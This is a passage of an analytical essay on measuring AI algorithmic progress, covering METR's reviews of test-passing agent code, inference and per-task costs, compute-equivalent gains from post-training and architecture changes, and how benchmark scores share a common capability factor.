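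An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet then attempted the issues without seeing the tests that the human authors had written for their own solutions. It passed those tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points.

Researchers at METR next reviewed 15 of the agent's contributions by hand and found that none was ready to merge into the project without substantial further work. Only four of the 15 had passed the automatic tests, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one had a fault in its main function that the automatic tests had missed.

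Zero out of four is weak evidence about the share of test-passing work that people would accept. Even if people would accept half of such work, all four would be rejected about 6% of the time.

The repair times are more informative. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make a contribution mergeable. The average was 26 minutes for the four that passed the tests, which implies about 48 for the others. Contributions that passed were therefore better, but repairing them would still take about a third of the time a person had needed for the whole job.

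Repair time may also be better to hold fixed than the share of work that is ready to merge. If no contribution is mergeable, that share is zero whether repairs take 40 minutes or five, so a halving time based on it would not reflect the improvement. However, METR warns that its estimates are very rough, and the reviewers were not the original authors.

Repair also takes up only part of the time people spend using an agent, since they have to write the instructions, wait and check the result. The issues came from a trial in which AI tools had slowed experienced developers down.

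In a larger study in 2026, METR had four maintainers of three projects review 296 AI-written contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that, after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the contributions that passed the automatic tests. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.)

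METR doesn't claim that the models are incapable of better work. A human developer would have received comments and tried again, but the agents had no chance to. Both projects in the earlier study also had unusually high standards, and that study used a basic agent without tools designed for the model.

### When the gap biases a halving time

A halving time based on test results can still be right when some of the work that passes the tests is not acceptable. Suppose maintainers would merge half of every model's test-passing work. Two models that each pass 60% of the tests would then each produce mergeable work 30% of the time. Matching models on either figure gives the same pairs, and therefore the same halving time.

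The bias appears when the gap differs between older and newer models. Suppose an older model passes 60% of the tests, and half of its passing work is mergeable. A year later, a newer model passes 60% with a tenth of the training compute, but only a third of its passing work is mergeable. By the maintainers' standard, the older model succeeds 30% of the time and the newer model succeeds 20% of the time.

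If the log-odds of producing mergeable work rise by one for every tenfold increase in compute, the newer model would need about 3.5 times as much compute to catch up. The real saving would then be 2.9-fold rather than tenfold, and the halving time would be almost eight months rather than less than four. If the gap had shrunk, progress measured by the automatic tests would have looked too slow.

The gap seems to vary between models. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* reports that maintainers would reject between half and two-thirds of test-passing contributions, depending on the model, which is the range used in the example. daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, a summary of the same study, mentions tentative evidence that quality, as maintainers judge it, is improving more slowly than test scores.

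The gap could plausibly widen, because developers increasingly train models with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade, and the models may improve fastest at whatever the program checks. But developers can also train models using other models' judgements of documentation or code quality, which might narrow the gap. To find out which effect is larger, the same reviewers would have to assess work from both old and new models.

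### Running cost as part of the definition

A trained model can also get better results by using more inference compute. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), an agent given the original description of one coding task solved it 47% of the time with low thinking effort and 99% of the time with high effort. When the researchers described the task in more structured ways, the agent succeeded 99.6% of the time. On most of the other tasks, the agent nearly always succeeded anyway.

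Scher's check on his catch-up estimate involves the same issue. He compared two models from Alibaba, released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasons at length before it answers. It beat the older model's scores after using about a tenth of the training compute:

| | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 8.6 × 10^24 | 7.8 × 10^23 |
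| Tokens written to complete the AAII tests | 8.5 million | 60 million |
| Price per million output tokens | $0.40 | $0.60 |
| Approximate cost of the tests | $3.40 | $38 |

An 11-fold saving in seven and a half months is about 46× a year. But the newer model generated seven times as many tokens and cost 11 times as much to use. At Alibaba's own prices, using it would have cost $151. Someone with a fixed budget per task might have found the older model more useful.

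Much of that extra cost does not come from extra computation. Running a model takes roughly two operations per token for each parameter in use. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time, compared with 72 billion in the older model, so by this rule it used less than a third as much arithmetic on the tests. The rule leaves out some work, such as keeping track of very long answers. Still, "equal running cost" can mean equal tokens, equal operations or equal dollars, and the three give different results here.

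Scher also compared the base versions of the two models and found that they performed very similarly. Although he used different benchmarks for this comparison, the result suggests that the saving in training compute does not depend entirely on long answers.

### Should inference compute be held fixed?

Scher argues that running costs matter little for dangerous uses, citing a study in which language models developed working software exploits for about $24 each. A criminal group with any real budget could afford that many times over, so whether a model can do the task at all matters more to the group than the cost of running it.

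The commenter who had criticised his method disagreed about which tasks to consider. Researchers measure catch-up progress to learn what people must pay for a given benefit, and training compute used to be a good proxy for that. It no longer is for reasoning models, because a developer can spend less on training while the user spends more on each answer. The commenter thought current models were far from being able to carry out a catastrophe cheaply, so it made more sense to look at the hardest economically valuable tasks, where running costs do matter.

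The number of times people will use the model explains much of this disagreement. Suppose an older model took 10^25 FLOP to train and uses 10^14 per task, while a newer one took 10^24 to train and uses 10^15 per task. The newer model needs less compute in total until it has done 10 billion tasks. A group that wants a thousand exploits will stay far below that number, so nearly all of the difference in its total compute comes from training. A company that handles a billion tasks a day would reach 10 billion in ten days.

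For commercial work, a cost limit can be set relative to what a person would charge. Redwood Research estimates that the best models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of the human cost, and that this share hasn't risen as models have improved. Bills have grown because models now take on longer tasks. If the 3% is the cost of one attempt, a success costs about 6% of the human cost, provided that failures are easy to spot.

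On those figures, running costs would rarely decide whether a model is worth using instead of a person. They could still decide which of two models to use, and a halving time is based on comparing models. A complete definition of the capability level would therefore include a budget, such as "solves half of these tasks for at most $5 each". A study could then look for the least training compute needed to meet both conditions.

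### Price per token and price per task

The price of a completed task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the task takes. If the price per token halves but the model uses three times as many tokens, the price per task rises by half.

Different kinds of tokens also have different prices. At low thinking effort, the text written by the agent in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* made up less than 4% of its tokens but 54% of its cost. Text it had already read and stored for reuse made up 90% of the tokens but 27% of the cost.

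*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measured both prices using methods that statistical agencies apply to goods whose quality keeps improving, such as computers. Zhu estimated each model's capability from its benchmark scores, then estimated how the price of a given capability changed from month to month. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token fell by about 40% a year (95% interval: 10% to 59%). Tracking the prices of individual models would have shown a fall of only 7% a year, because most of the improvement came from better models entering the market at similar prices.

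Zhu could not tell whether the price per task had risen or fallen. Two of the three estimates show a rise and one shows a fall, but all three intervals include no change. The main problem is that the token counts date from July or August 2026, so Zhu had to assume that each model had always used that many tokens. In an early version of the paper, Zhu claimed that the price per task had stopped falling, but has since withdrawn that result.

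Zhu's work also shows a problem with holding a capability index fixed. Six of the ten benchmarks that connect older models to newer ones showed signs of possible contamination. Leaving out those six barely changed the ranking of the models; the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998. But in an analysis that takes each capability estimate at face value, the yearly fall in price went from 59% to 32%, because the rate depends on how far apart the models are in capability, which a ranking doesn't capture. In the main analysis, the change was smaller and could have been due to chance.

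Studies that track the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance find that prices fall much faster. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of a given benchmark performance falls by 5× to 10× a year, counting the full cost of running the benchmark. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI falls 13× a year, based on the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget at each level. Zhu's price per task can't be used to test this, because it covers only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI found to be cheapest at some level.

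Scher found that the price per token alone, for fixed scores on the AAII, fell by a median of 37× a year and a weighted average of 82×. Both rates are several times faster than the one Gundlach and colleagues found for the cost of running whole benchmarks. Newer models' longer answers could explain part of the difference, but the studies also used different tests and methods.

None of these prices gives a halving time for training compute. They also depend on hardware, competition and how much profit companies want. To separate out some of these influences, Gundlach and colleagues used only open models, which many companies can offer, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. The remaining improvement of around 3× a year is in how efficiently models run, which can change at a different rate from the compute needed to train them.

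## Compute-equivalent gain and its dependence on scale

Nobody can directly compare a technique that lowers a model's loss by 2% with one that adds ten points to its score on a mathematics test. Researchers get round this by converting both improvements into training compute. Suppose method A reaches performance P with compute F, and a reference method needs compute F′ to reach the same P. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of A over the reference method is

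CEG = F′ / F

If A reaches a loss of 2.5 with 10^22 FLOP and the reference method needs 5 × 10^22, the CEG is 5. On a chart of scaling curves, this is the horizontal gap between the two methods at height P.

A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) compares two methods and has no units. A model's effective compute, measured in FLOP, is its actual training compute multiplied by the CEG of its methods. For example, if method A has a CEG of 5, a model trained with it using 10^24 FLOP has an effective compute of 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Neither quantity involves time, so calculating a halving time also requires dates.

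Multiplying a series of gains gives the total saving, which can be converted to an annual factor and a halving time. Suppose developers adopt three improvements over three years, with gains of 2, 1.5 and 4, each measured against the method before it. The total is 12, the annual factor is 2.3, and the halving time is ten months. If training compute also grew 4× a year, effective compute grew 9.2× a year. This calculation assumes that the gains multiply and that each gain is the same at every amount of compute, but both assumptions often fail.

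### Converting post-training techniques into compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses the CEG to compare five kinds of technique that developers apply after pre-training. The table gives one example of each, with its CEG, the one-time compute it needs as a share of the original training compute, and the compute needed to run the model with it as a multiple of the compute needed without it.

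| Kind | Example | Gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer: teach a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | 1× |
| Prompting | Chain of thought: show the model examples of step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10× |
| Scaffolding | LATS: a program that has the model try, test and revise solutions | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | 80× |
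| Choosing solutions | Verification: a second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200× |
| Data | Minerva: train further on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on hard mathematics | 10% | 1× |

Davidson and colleagues used results from other papers rather than running their own experiments. They looked for cases where a small model with the technique outperformed a larger model without it. Dividing the larger model's training compute by the smaller one's gives a lower bound on the gain, so many of the figures are reported as "over" a given value.

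In the original work on verification, for example, researchers had a GPT-3 model write 100 solutions to each of 7,500 school mathematics problems, then fine-tuned a copy of it to predict which solutions were correct. At about 200 tokens per solution, that is 150 million tokens of extra training, or 0.05% of the 300 billion tokens that GPT-3 models saw in pre-training. For each new problem, the model wrote 100 solutions and submitted the one its copy rated highest. A small GPT-3 model using this method beat a model about 26 times its size that had only been fine-tuned to give correct answers. Both models saw the same number of tokens in pre-training, so the larger one took about 26 times as much compute to train.

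The smaller model took less computation to train, but not to use. Writing and rating 100 solutions takes about 200 times as much computation as writing one. If computation per token is proportional to model size, the smaller model needed nearly eight times as much computation per problem as the larger model it beat. The CEG does not include this computation.

Toolformer's CEG ranged from 1 to more than 20, depending on the task. It started from a model that took about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. On questions about facts, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train. On another set of question-answering benchmarks, it beat a model that took seven times as much. On translation, it showed no significant improvement, although one of its tools was a translation system.

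Minerva's gains varied even more. Minerva is Google's PaLM trained further on scientific text with its mathematical notation intact, and its gains were measured against the original PaLM models. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, so the gain was over 67. On two easier benchmarks, the 62-billion-parameter Minerva did slightly worse than the largest PaLM, so the gain was below 9.

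Davidson and colleagues also estimated these gains exactly, by assuming that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

| Technique | MATH | University course problems | GSM8K | MMLU science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on cleaned papers | 1,700 | 67 | 5 | 5 |
| The same, plus a majority vote among many answers | 1,200,000 | 2,400 | 6 | 12 |

They consider some of these figures implausibly high. A huge CEG can mean that a technique is very good, but it can also mean that extra compute barely raises that score. Suppose a technique adds 8 points. If ten times as much compute adds 20 points, the CEG is 10^(8/20), or about 2.5. If ten times as much compute adds only 2 points, the same 8-point improvement has a CEG of 10^(8/2), or 10,000.

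The choice of metric can also favour the technique. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, has a gain of over 3,900 when measured by how often people prefer its answers, but its training directly optimised a prediction of those preferences. It showed no gain on many standard language benchmarks. People who invent a technique also tend to test it where it helps. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from chain of thought on newer models and other datasets.

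The paper expresses little confidence in any single estimate but describes the set as a whole as informative. Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and the one-time compute they required was typically below 1% of the original training compute. I would trust the compute figures more than the gains, because they follow from published counts of tokens and parameters, while the gains depend on which benchmarks the original papers reported.

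### The gain from reasoning training

The best-known CEG for recent models is the tenfold gain from early reasoning training. In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating the scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their pre-training compute, found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, the result was about 9.

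They repeated this on MATH and on a mock version of AIME, an American mathematics competition, with several other pairs of models. The estimates fell between 1 and 100, centred around 10. The extra training probably used less than 20% of the original model's compute.

The pairs involve some guesswork. For example, o3 may have started from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. Also, as with any curve fitted to models from different years, some of the improvement that the reference curve attributes to compute comes from better methods, so the estimated gain may be too small.

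A reasoning model also writes much more before it answers, and part of the gain comes from that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, which makes it possible to roughly separate the effect of longer thinking from that of reasoning training. Ho and Berg found that the two contributed about equally, so if the total gain is 10, each contributes a factor of about 3. Extended thinking made the model write 10 to 20 times as many tokens, so about half of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) comes with a large running cost.

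The gain also depends on the task. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget, the gain was four times as high on the mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. GeoBench, a test of identifying where a photograph was taken, showed little improvement.

### Where the unit breaks down

For some tasks F′ does not exist. Davidson and colleagues describe a system that connects GPT-4 to laboratory equipment and synthesises chemicals. No amount of training compute would let a language model do this without that connection, so they gave no CEG for the system, or for many other scaffolding techniques. A trend that excludes such techniques will miss some of the most useful progress, but no finite CEG would make sense for them.

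In other cases, F′ may exist, but nobody has trained a reference model that large. For LATS on a set of multi-step questions, Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of about 400 by extrapolating a line through two points. GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5, and they assumed it took ten times as much compute. LATS scored 39 points higher than an earlier agent, so they calculated 10^(39/15). OpenAI has not published either model's compute. If GPT-4 took only five times as much as GPT-3.5, the same calculation gives 66. Ho and Berg add that a very large F′ can correspond to a training run that is impossible because there isn't enough text.

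Distillation causes a different problem because it needs a stronger model as a teacher. Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters, learned from answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This extra training took about 2.5% of Orca's original training compute. Orca then roughly matched ChatGPT, which Davidson and colleagues guess took ten times as much compute to train, so its CEG is about 10. But a leading model has no stronger teacher, so multiplying its compute by 10 would give an effective compute that no developer could reach through distillation.

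Multiplying the gains from individual improvements can also overstate their combined gain. Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* with a "retro" transformer, which undoes four improvements made since the original 2017 design. The gains from these improvements, measured separately, multiplied to 3.4, but the modern design was only 1.3 times as efficient as the retro one. Over the whole span from an LSTM to a modern transformer, multiplying the separately measured gains gave 16.7, while the measured combined gain was 6.3. A later version of the paper raises these two figures to 21.7 and 7.9.

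They explain this with an analogy to cars. A modern car with a Ford Model T engine might run worse than the Model T did, because the old engine doesn't suit the other parts. Similarly, removing one component from a modern model can reduce performance by more than that component contributed to progress. A researcher who measures every improvement this way and multiplies the results will overestimate total progress.

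### The same improvement at different scales

Some techniques in Davidson and colleagues' survey had larger estimated gains in larger models. One lets a model look up similar passages while it predicts the next token. On a collection of web pages, its gain was at least 8 for a model with 172 million parameters and at least 17 for one with 425 million. Because these are lower bounds, they don't prove that the gain grew. Davidson and colleagues did not try to measure the effect of scale, and calculated each gain at whatever model size the original paper had used.

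Gundlach and colleagues measured how compute-equivalent gain (CEG) depends on scale by replacing the single CEG with a function that can give a different gain at each amount of compute. To estimate it for the switch from LSTMs to transformers, they trained both on the same web text, at eight sizes each. The transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had between 1.6 and 11.2 million. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results at each amount of compute.

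The LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 26 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4. The transformer reaches a loss of 5.3 with about 10^15 FLOP. With the fitted exponent of 0.094, lowering its reducible loss from 3.4 to 2.5 to reach 4.4 multiplies the compute it needs by (3.4/2.5)^(1/0.094) ≈ 26, to roughly 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

If the gain follows a power law between these points, its exponent is

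x = ln(26 / 6.3) / ln(3 × 10^16 / 10^15) = 1.42 / 3.40 ≈ 0.42

Every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute then multiplies its gain over the LSTM by 10^0.42, or about 2.6.

The slopes of the two curves give the same exponent. Suppose the reducible loss is proportional to F^(−p) for the transformer and to F^(−q) for the LSTM. To match the transformer's loss at compute F, the LSTM then needs compute proportional to F^(p/q), so the gain is proportional to F^(p/q − 1). If p equals q, the gain is constant. In the later version of the paper, p is 0.093 and q is 0.067, which gives an exponent of 0.39. In that version, the gains at the two losses are 7.9 and 29.

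These small differences in slope greatly change the estimated gain far from the data. At 10^23 FLOP, the two original points imply a gain of 6.3 × (10^8)^0.42, or about 14,000. With an exponent of 0.39 instead of 0.42, the gain would be about 8,000. The paper's first version gives a total of 21,400 at 2 × 10^23 FLOP, where the line through the two points gives about 19,000. The agreement is partly luck, since the published total also includes a factor of two for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token.

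The gain also depends on which model has this budget. The factor of 14,000 is how much more compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer trained with this budget. The same two curves imply that a transformer would need about 800 times less compute to match an LSTM trained with this budget. The smaller factor is the relevant one for the cost of matching an old model.

### Which innovations account for the total

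For 2023, Gundlach and colleagues take 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as the typical compute of a notable model. At that scale, they estimate that better methods had saved a factor of 6,930 since 2012:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 725 |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 |

The second row refers to a correction in how developers divide extra compute between model size and training text. An influential 2020 paper had advised them to put most of it into larger models, but the Chinchilla paper of 2022 found that they should increase both in equal proportion. Using the wrong balance multiplies the compute needed for the same performance by a factor that grows with the size of the training run, reaching almost ten at 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

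Most other improvements were small and roughly the same at every scale. A newer activation function (which transforms the signals inside the network) gave a gain of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding each token's position gave 1.44. Changing the schedule for the learning rate, which controls how much each training step alters the model, made a difference of less than 5%. Gundlach and colleagues noticed that papers introducing a technique usually reported larger gains than later papers that compared several techniques.

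At 2 × 10^23 FLOP, the two changes that depend on scale account for 91% of the logarithm of the total gain. The two changes multiply to about 8,500, and the total gain is 21,400.

A total gain of 6,930× over eleven years is 2.23× a year, which halves the compute needed every ten months. The later version of the paper lowers the total to 3,360× and the rate to 2.1× a year, a halving every eleven months. Progress was much slower at the small scale of the experiments. At a loss of 5.3, the total gain was about 60×, or 1.45× a year (a halving every 22 months), even with estimates from other papers for mixture-of-experts models, better datasets and better tokenizers. The 6,930× total leaves out datasets and tokenizers, so the gap would be wider in a like-for-like comparison.

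Gundlach and colleagues compare their estimated gain of 6,930 with the 22,000 implied by the eight-month halving time for perplexity, and conclude that only a factor of about three remains unexplained. That factor looks too low, because halving every eight months for eleven years gives a gain of about 93,000, which leaves a factor of about 13 unexplained. Better data and tokenizers could explain part of that.

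### How far the experiments can be trusted

The largest transformer in these experiments took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, which is five orders of magnitude below the 2023 scale to which Gundlach and colleagues extend their curves. By the same estimate, the largest LSTM took about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, but an LSTM would need nearly 10^18 to match the transformer at a loss of 4.4. So the gain of 26 probably already depends on extending the LSTM's curve beyond the measured runs.

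The LSTM may also have had worse settings than the transformer, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and few have tried to scale LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues found that removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, cut the loss of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. They accept that changing other settings might also narrow the gap or change its slope.

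Evidence from other studies is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite work on speech models that also found a steeper curve for transformers, and work on translation that found little difference between architectures. Their curves imply that switching to transformers gave a gain of about 91 at the scale of 2017. Ho and colleagues estimated 60, and another study estimated 20 to 50 at around 10^19 FLOP. Both estimates are well above 6.3, which supports the idea that the gain grows with scale, but they are below the extrapolated 91, so it may grow more slowly than the fitted curves suggest.

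Even if the curves are right, they measure frontier progress rather than catch-up. A gain of 6,930 means that an LSTM would need about 9 × 10^25 FLOP to match a model trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Nobody trained such an LSTM, so the gain is weak evidence of how fast the cost of reaching any real model's performance fell.

The choice of reference method affects how fast the measured gain grows, as well as its size. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that training compute grows 4.2× a year. With an exponent of 0.42, this growth alone would raise the transformer's gain over the LSTM by about 1.8× a year, even without any new inventions. Measured against an earlier transformer with the same slope, the gain would stay constant.

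A statement such as "this method is 20 times more efficient" is therefore incomplete without a reference method, a metric and a scale. Similarly, effective compute, which is a model's compute multiplied by a CEG, only makes sense if the CEG holds at that model's scale.

### If better methods only help large models

An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses a very simple model to show what scale dependence could mean for future progress. Let A be the quality of the available methods, T the training compute and C the resulting capability. The conventional assumption is that

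C = A × T

Here better methods help equally at every scale, and A × T is effective compute. The alternative is an extreme case in which methods help only when there is enough compute to use them:

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose T is 100, in arbitrary units. Raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000 in both versions. Raising A again to 1,000 raises capability to 100,000 in the first version, but in the second it stays at 10,000, because it cannot exceed T² and raising that limit requires more compute.

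The second version also sets a minimum on the compute needed to reach any fixed capability level. Reaching a level of 10,000, for example, requires 1,000 units of compute when A is 10 and 100 units when A is 100. After that, better methods don't reduce the requirement, because a training run with fewer than 100 units can't use them. The halving time for that level becomes infinite, while the compute needed for higher levels keeps falling. A group with little compute would stop catching up even though the field was still improving.

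A would also become harder to measure. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they usually infer it by dividing capability by compute. In the second version, this division gives T once A exceeds T. If developers then quadruple their compute, the measured quality of their methods also quadruples, even though the methods haven't changed.

Real methods surely lie between these extremes. According to the appendix, Gundlach and colleagues show "conclusively" that the conventional assumption is wrong. That word seems too strong, because their experiments reach only 10^17 FLOP and the result comes mostly from one change of architecture. Apart from the correction to the balance of model size and data, their other improvements behaved much as the conventional assumption predicts.

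The appendix also gives a reason why progress might continue with fixed compute. Developers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they were planning large runs. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as some academic groups already do, and the past bias towards large scale could weaken. Experiments on methods that developers have already chosen can't settle this. A better test would be to give researchers a fixed, small amount of compute for several years and measure how quickly their results improve, which is close to what the GPT-2 speedruns do.

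## How a cheap model can match a score without matching the model

A compute-equivalent gain compares two models at the same score, and so does a halving time. But two models can reach the same score with different abilities. To see how, treat a model's capability as a list of skills and a benchmark as a weighted sum of those skills:

score = w₁ × skill₁ + w₂ × skill₂ + …, where the weights add up to 1

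Suppose there are only two skills, reasoning and breadth of knowledge. Test A weights reasoning at 0.9 and breadth at 0.1, while Test B weights reasoning at 0.3 and breadth at 0.7.

| | Reasoning | Breadth | Score on test A | Score on test B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60 | 80 | 62 | 74 |
| Cheap model | 66 | 26 | 62 | 38 |

On test A, one point of reasoning counts as much as nine points of breadth, so the cheap model makes up for 54 missing points of breadth with 6 extra points of reasoning. Someone who saw only test A would think the two models were equally capable. But on test B, the cheap model gets about half the original's score.

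Real benchmarks aren't exact weighted sums. A chemistry question may need both facts and reasoning, in which case better reasoning can't make up for a missing fact. But many benchmarks mix questions that depend mostly on one skill with others that depend mostly on another, so a model can still offset weakness in one skill with strength in the other.

### What this does to measured costs

Suppose that training compute, in arbitrary units, is 10^(reasoning/20) + 10^(breadth/20), so that 20 more points of either skill take ten times as much compute for that skill. The original then took 1,000 units for reasoning and 10,000 for breadth. The cheap model took about 2,000 for reasoning and only 20 for breadth. Its developer used the same methods but left out most of the breadth, so training took 5.5 times less compute.

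Adding tests to the definition of a match cannot lower the minimum cost, because every model that passes two tests also passes each of them alone. With these invented costs, the cheapest model that scores 62 on test A costs about 1,700 units, and the cheapest that also scores 74 on test B costs about 9,200. An added test raises the minimum only if it measures something different, so a third test with the same weights as test A would have no effect.

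If a study starts from the original model's actual compute, that figure stays at 11,000 however many tests the study uses. Each extra test can then only shrink the measured saving, which here falls from 6.3-fold to 1.2-fold.

Specialisation can also distort a trend. If the first model on a trend line is general and a later one is specialised, the line shows a fall in cost even though nobody has rebuilt the general model more cheaply. If the cheap model in the example came out a year after the original, the 5.5-fold saving would look like a halving time of about five months. The switch to specialised models happens only once, so over five years the same saving averages only 1.4× a year. If every model on the line is specialised in the same way, the slope correctly describes how fast specialised models are getting cheaper.

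### How many dimensions the scores have

This would be a minor worry if skills always rose together. To check, researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then apply principal component analysis or the related factor analysis. The first principal component is the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variance between models as possible, and the next accounts for as much as possible of what is left. If ten benchmarks all measured one ability, the first component would account for nearly all the variance, whereas if they were unrelated, each component would account for about 10%.

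Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 base models on eight benchmarks. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three explained about 97%. The researchers interpret these three components as general capability, reasoning and programming.

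Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies the method to the data behind the ECI, where the first component explains only about half the variance. The second component is barely larger than chance would produce. It gives high weights to tests in which a model acts as an agent, such as by operating a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models score highest on it, hence the title, and GPT-5 is among the lowest.

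The prediction errors in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability implied, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses photographs. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified.

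Analyses from 2026 give a range of answers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) uses scores from a public leaderboard of open models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models and ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) includes a similar analysis. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyses 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve of its benchmarks.

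| Analysis | Variance explained by the first dimension | Dimensions found |
|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | Nearly 80% | Three, explaining about 97% |
| Epoch AI | About half | One, and a borderline second |
| Kearns | 72% of the variance the tests share | Five |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 75% | One |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | Almost 70% | Up to three |
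| Zhu | 79% | One |

All of the analyses find one dominant dimension, but they differ in how many smaller ones they find, partly because they use different rules for deciding which dimensions to keep. Most keep a dimension only if it is larger than the ones that appear in random data of the same size. A study that Zhu cites used a different rule and found eight dimensions in the scores of 60 models.

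Zhu also shows that a dimension can be too small to pass such a rule and still carry information. He hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the others. For four benchmarks of professional and agent work, a single average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement from using three factors held for linear prediction methods but reversed for methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well. One number therefore captures most, but probably not quite all, of the differences between these models.

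The common dimension may also be getting weaker. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the first component across four benchmarks explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The drop would fit growing specialisation, but the later group has only four models. Many models also scored near the ceiling on these old benchmarks, and small errors there can hide a real correlation. Krakauer calls the results provisional.

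### Why a common factor offers little reassurance

A general-purpose model that matches another on one benchmark will probably come close to it on the rest, but a model built to do well on one test may not.

A correlation between benchmarks depends on the models in the sample as well as on the benchmarks. For example, five invented general models might score 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 on reasoning and 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 on breadth. The two scores rise together, so one component explains 100% of the variance. Adding the cheap model, which scores 66 on reasoning and 26 on breadth, lowers that share to 58%, close to the 50% minimum for two skills. The first five models gave no evidence that such a model was possible, because nobody had tried to build one.

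Ruan and colleagues' sample included model families trained mainly on code, such as StarCoder, which may be why they found a separate programming dimension. Without those families, programming might have looked inseparable from other abilities.

Release dates also strengthen these correlations, as they did the correlation between the capability index and time horizons. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but warns that benchmarks covering a long span of dates tend to correlate more strongly. In Zhu's data, removing the part of each score that release date predicts lowered the first factor's share of the common variance from 75% to 60%, though the uncertainty range for that change includes zero.

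Even general models with the same overall capability can score differently on a benchmark, because matching them holds the common factor fixed but leaves the variation that factor doesn't explain. Suppose scores on some benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points across models, and the common factor explains 80% of the variance. Among models with equal general capability, the standard deviation is still √0.2 × 20, or about 9 points. The gap between two such models then has a standard deviation of about 13 points. Some of that is noise, but it is similar in size to the gain from a tenfold increase in compute, which Denain found adds only about 12 points on GPQA Diamond. The unexplained 20% can therefore matter a great deal when estimating compute.

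A catch-up study selects the models that reached a given score with the least compute, rather than a random sample of models with that score. One way to save compute is to leave out whatever doesn't raise the test score.

How easily developers can do this depends on why the common factor exists. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer can't raise performance on one task without raising it on the others. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on all of them. Benchmark scores from general models look much the same in both worlds. Specialised models are better evidence because they show what happens when a developer stops trying to improve everything.

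### Small models that match large ones on some tests

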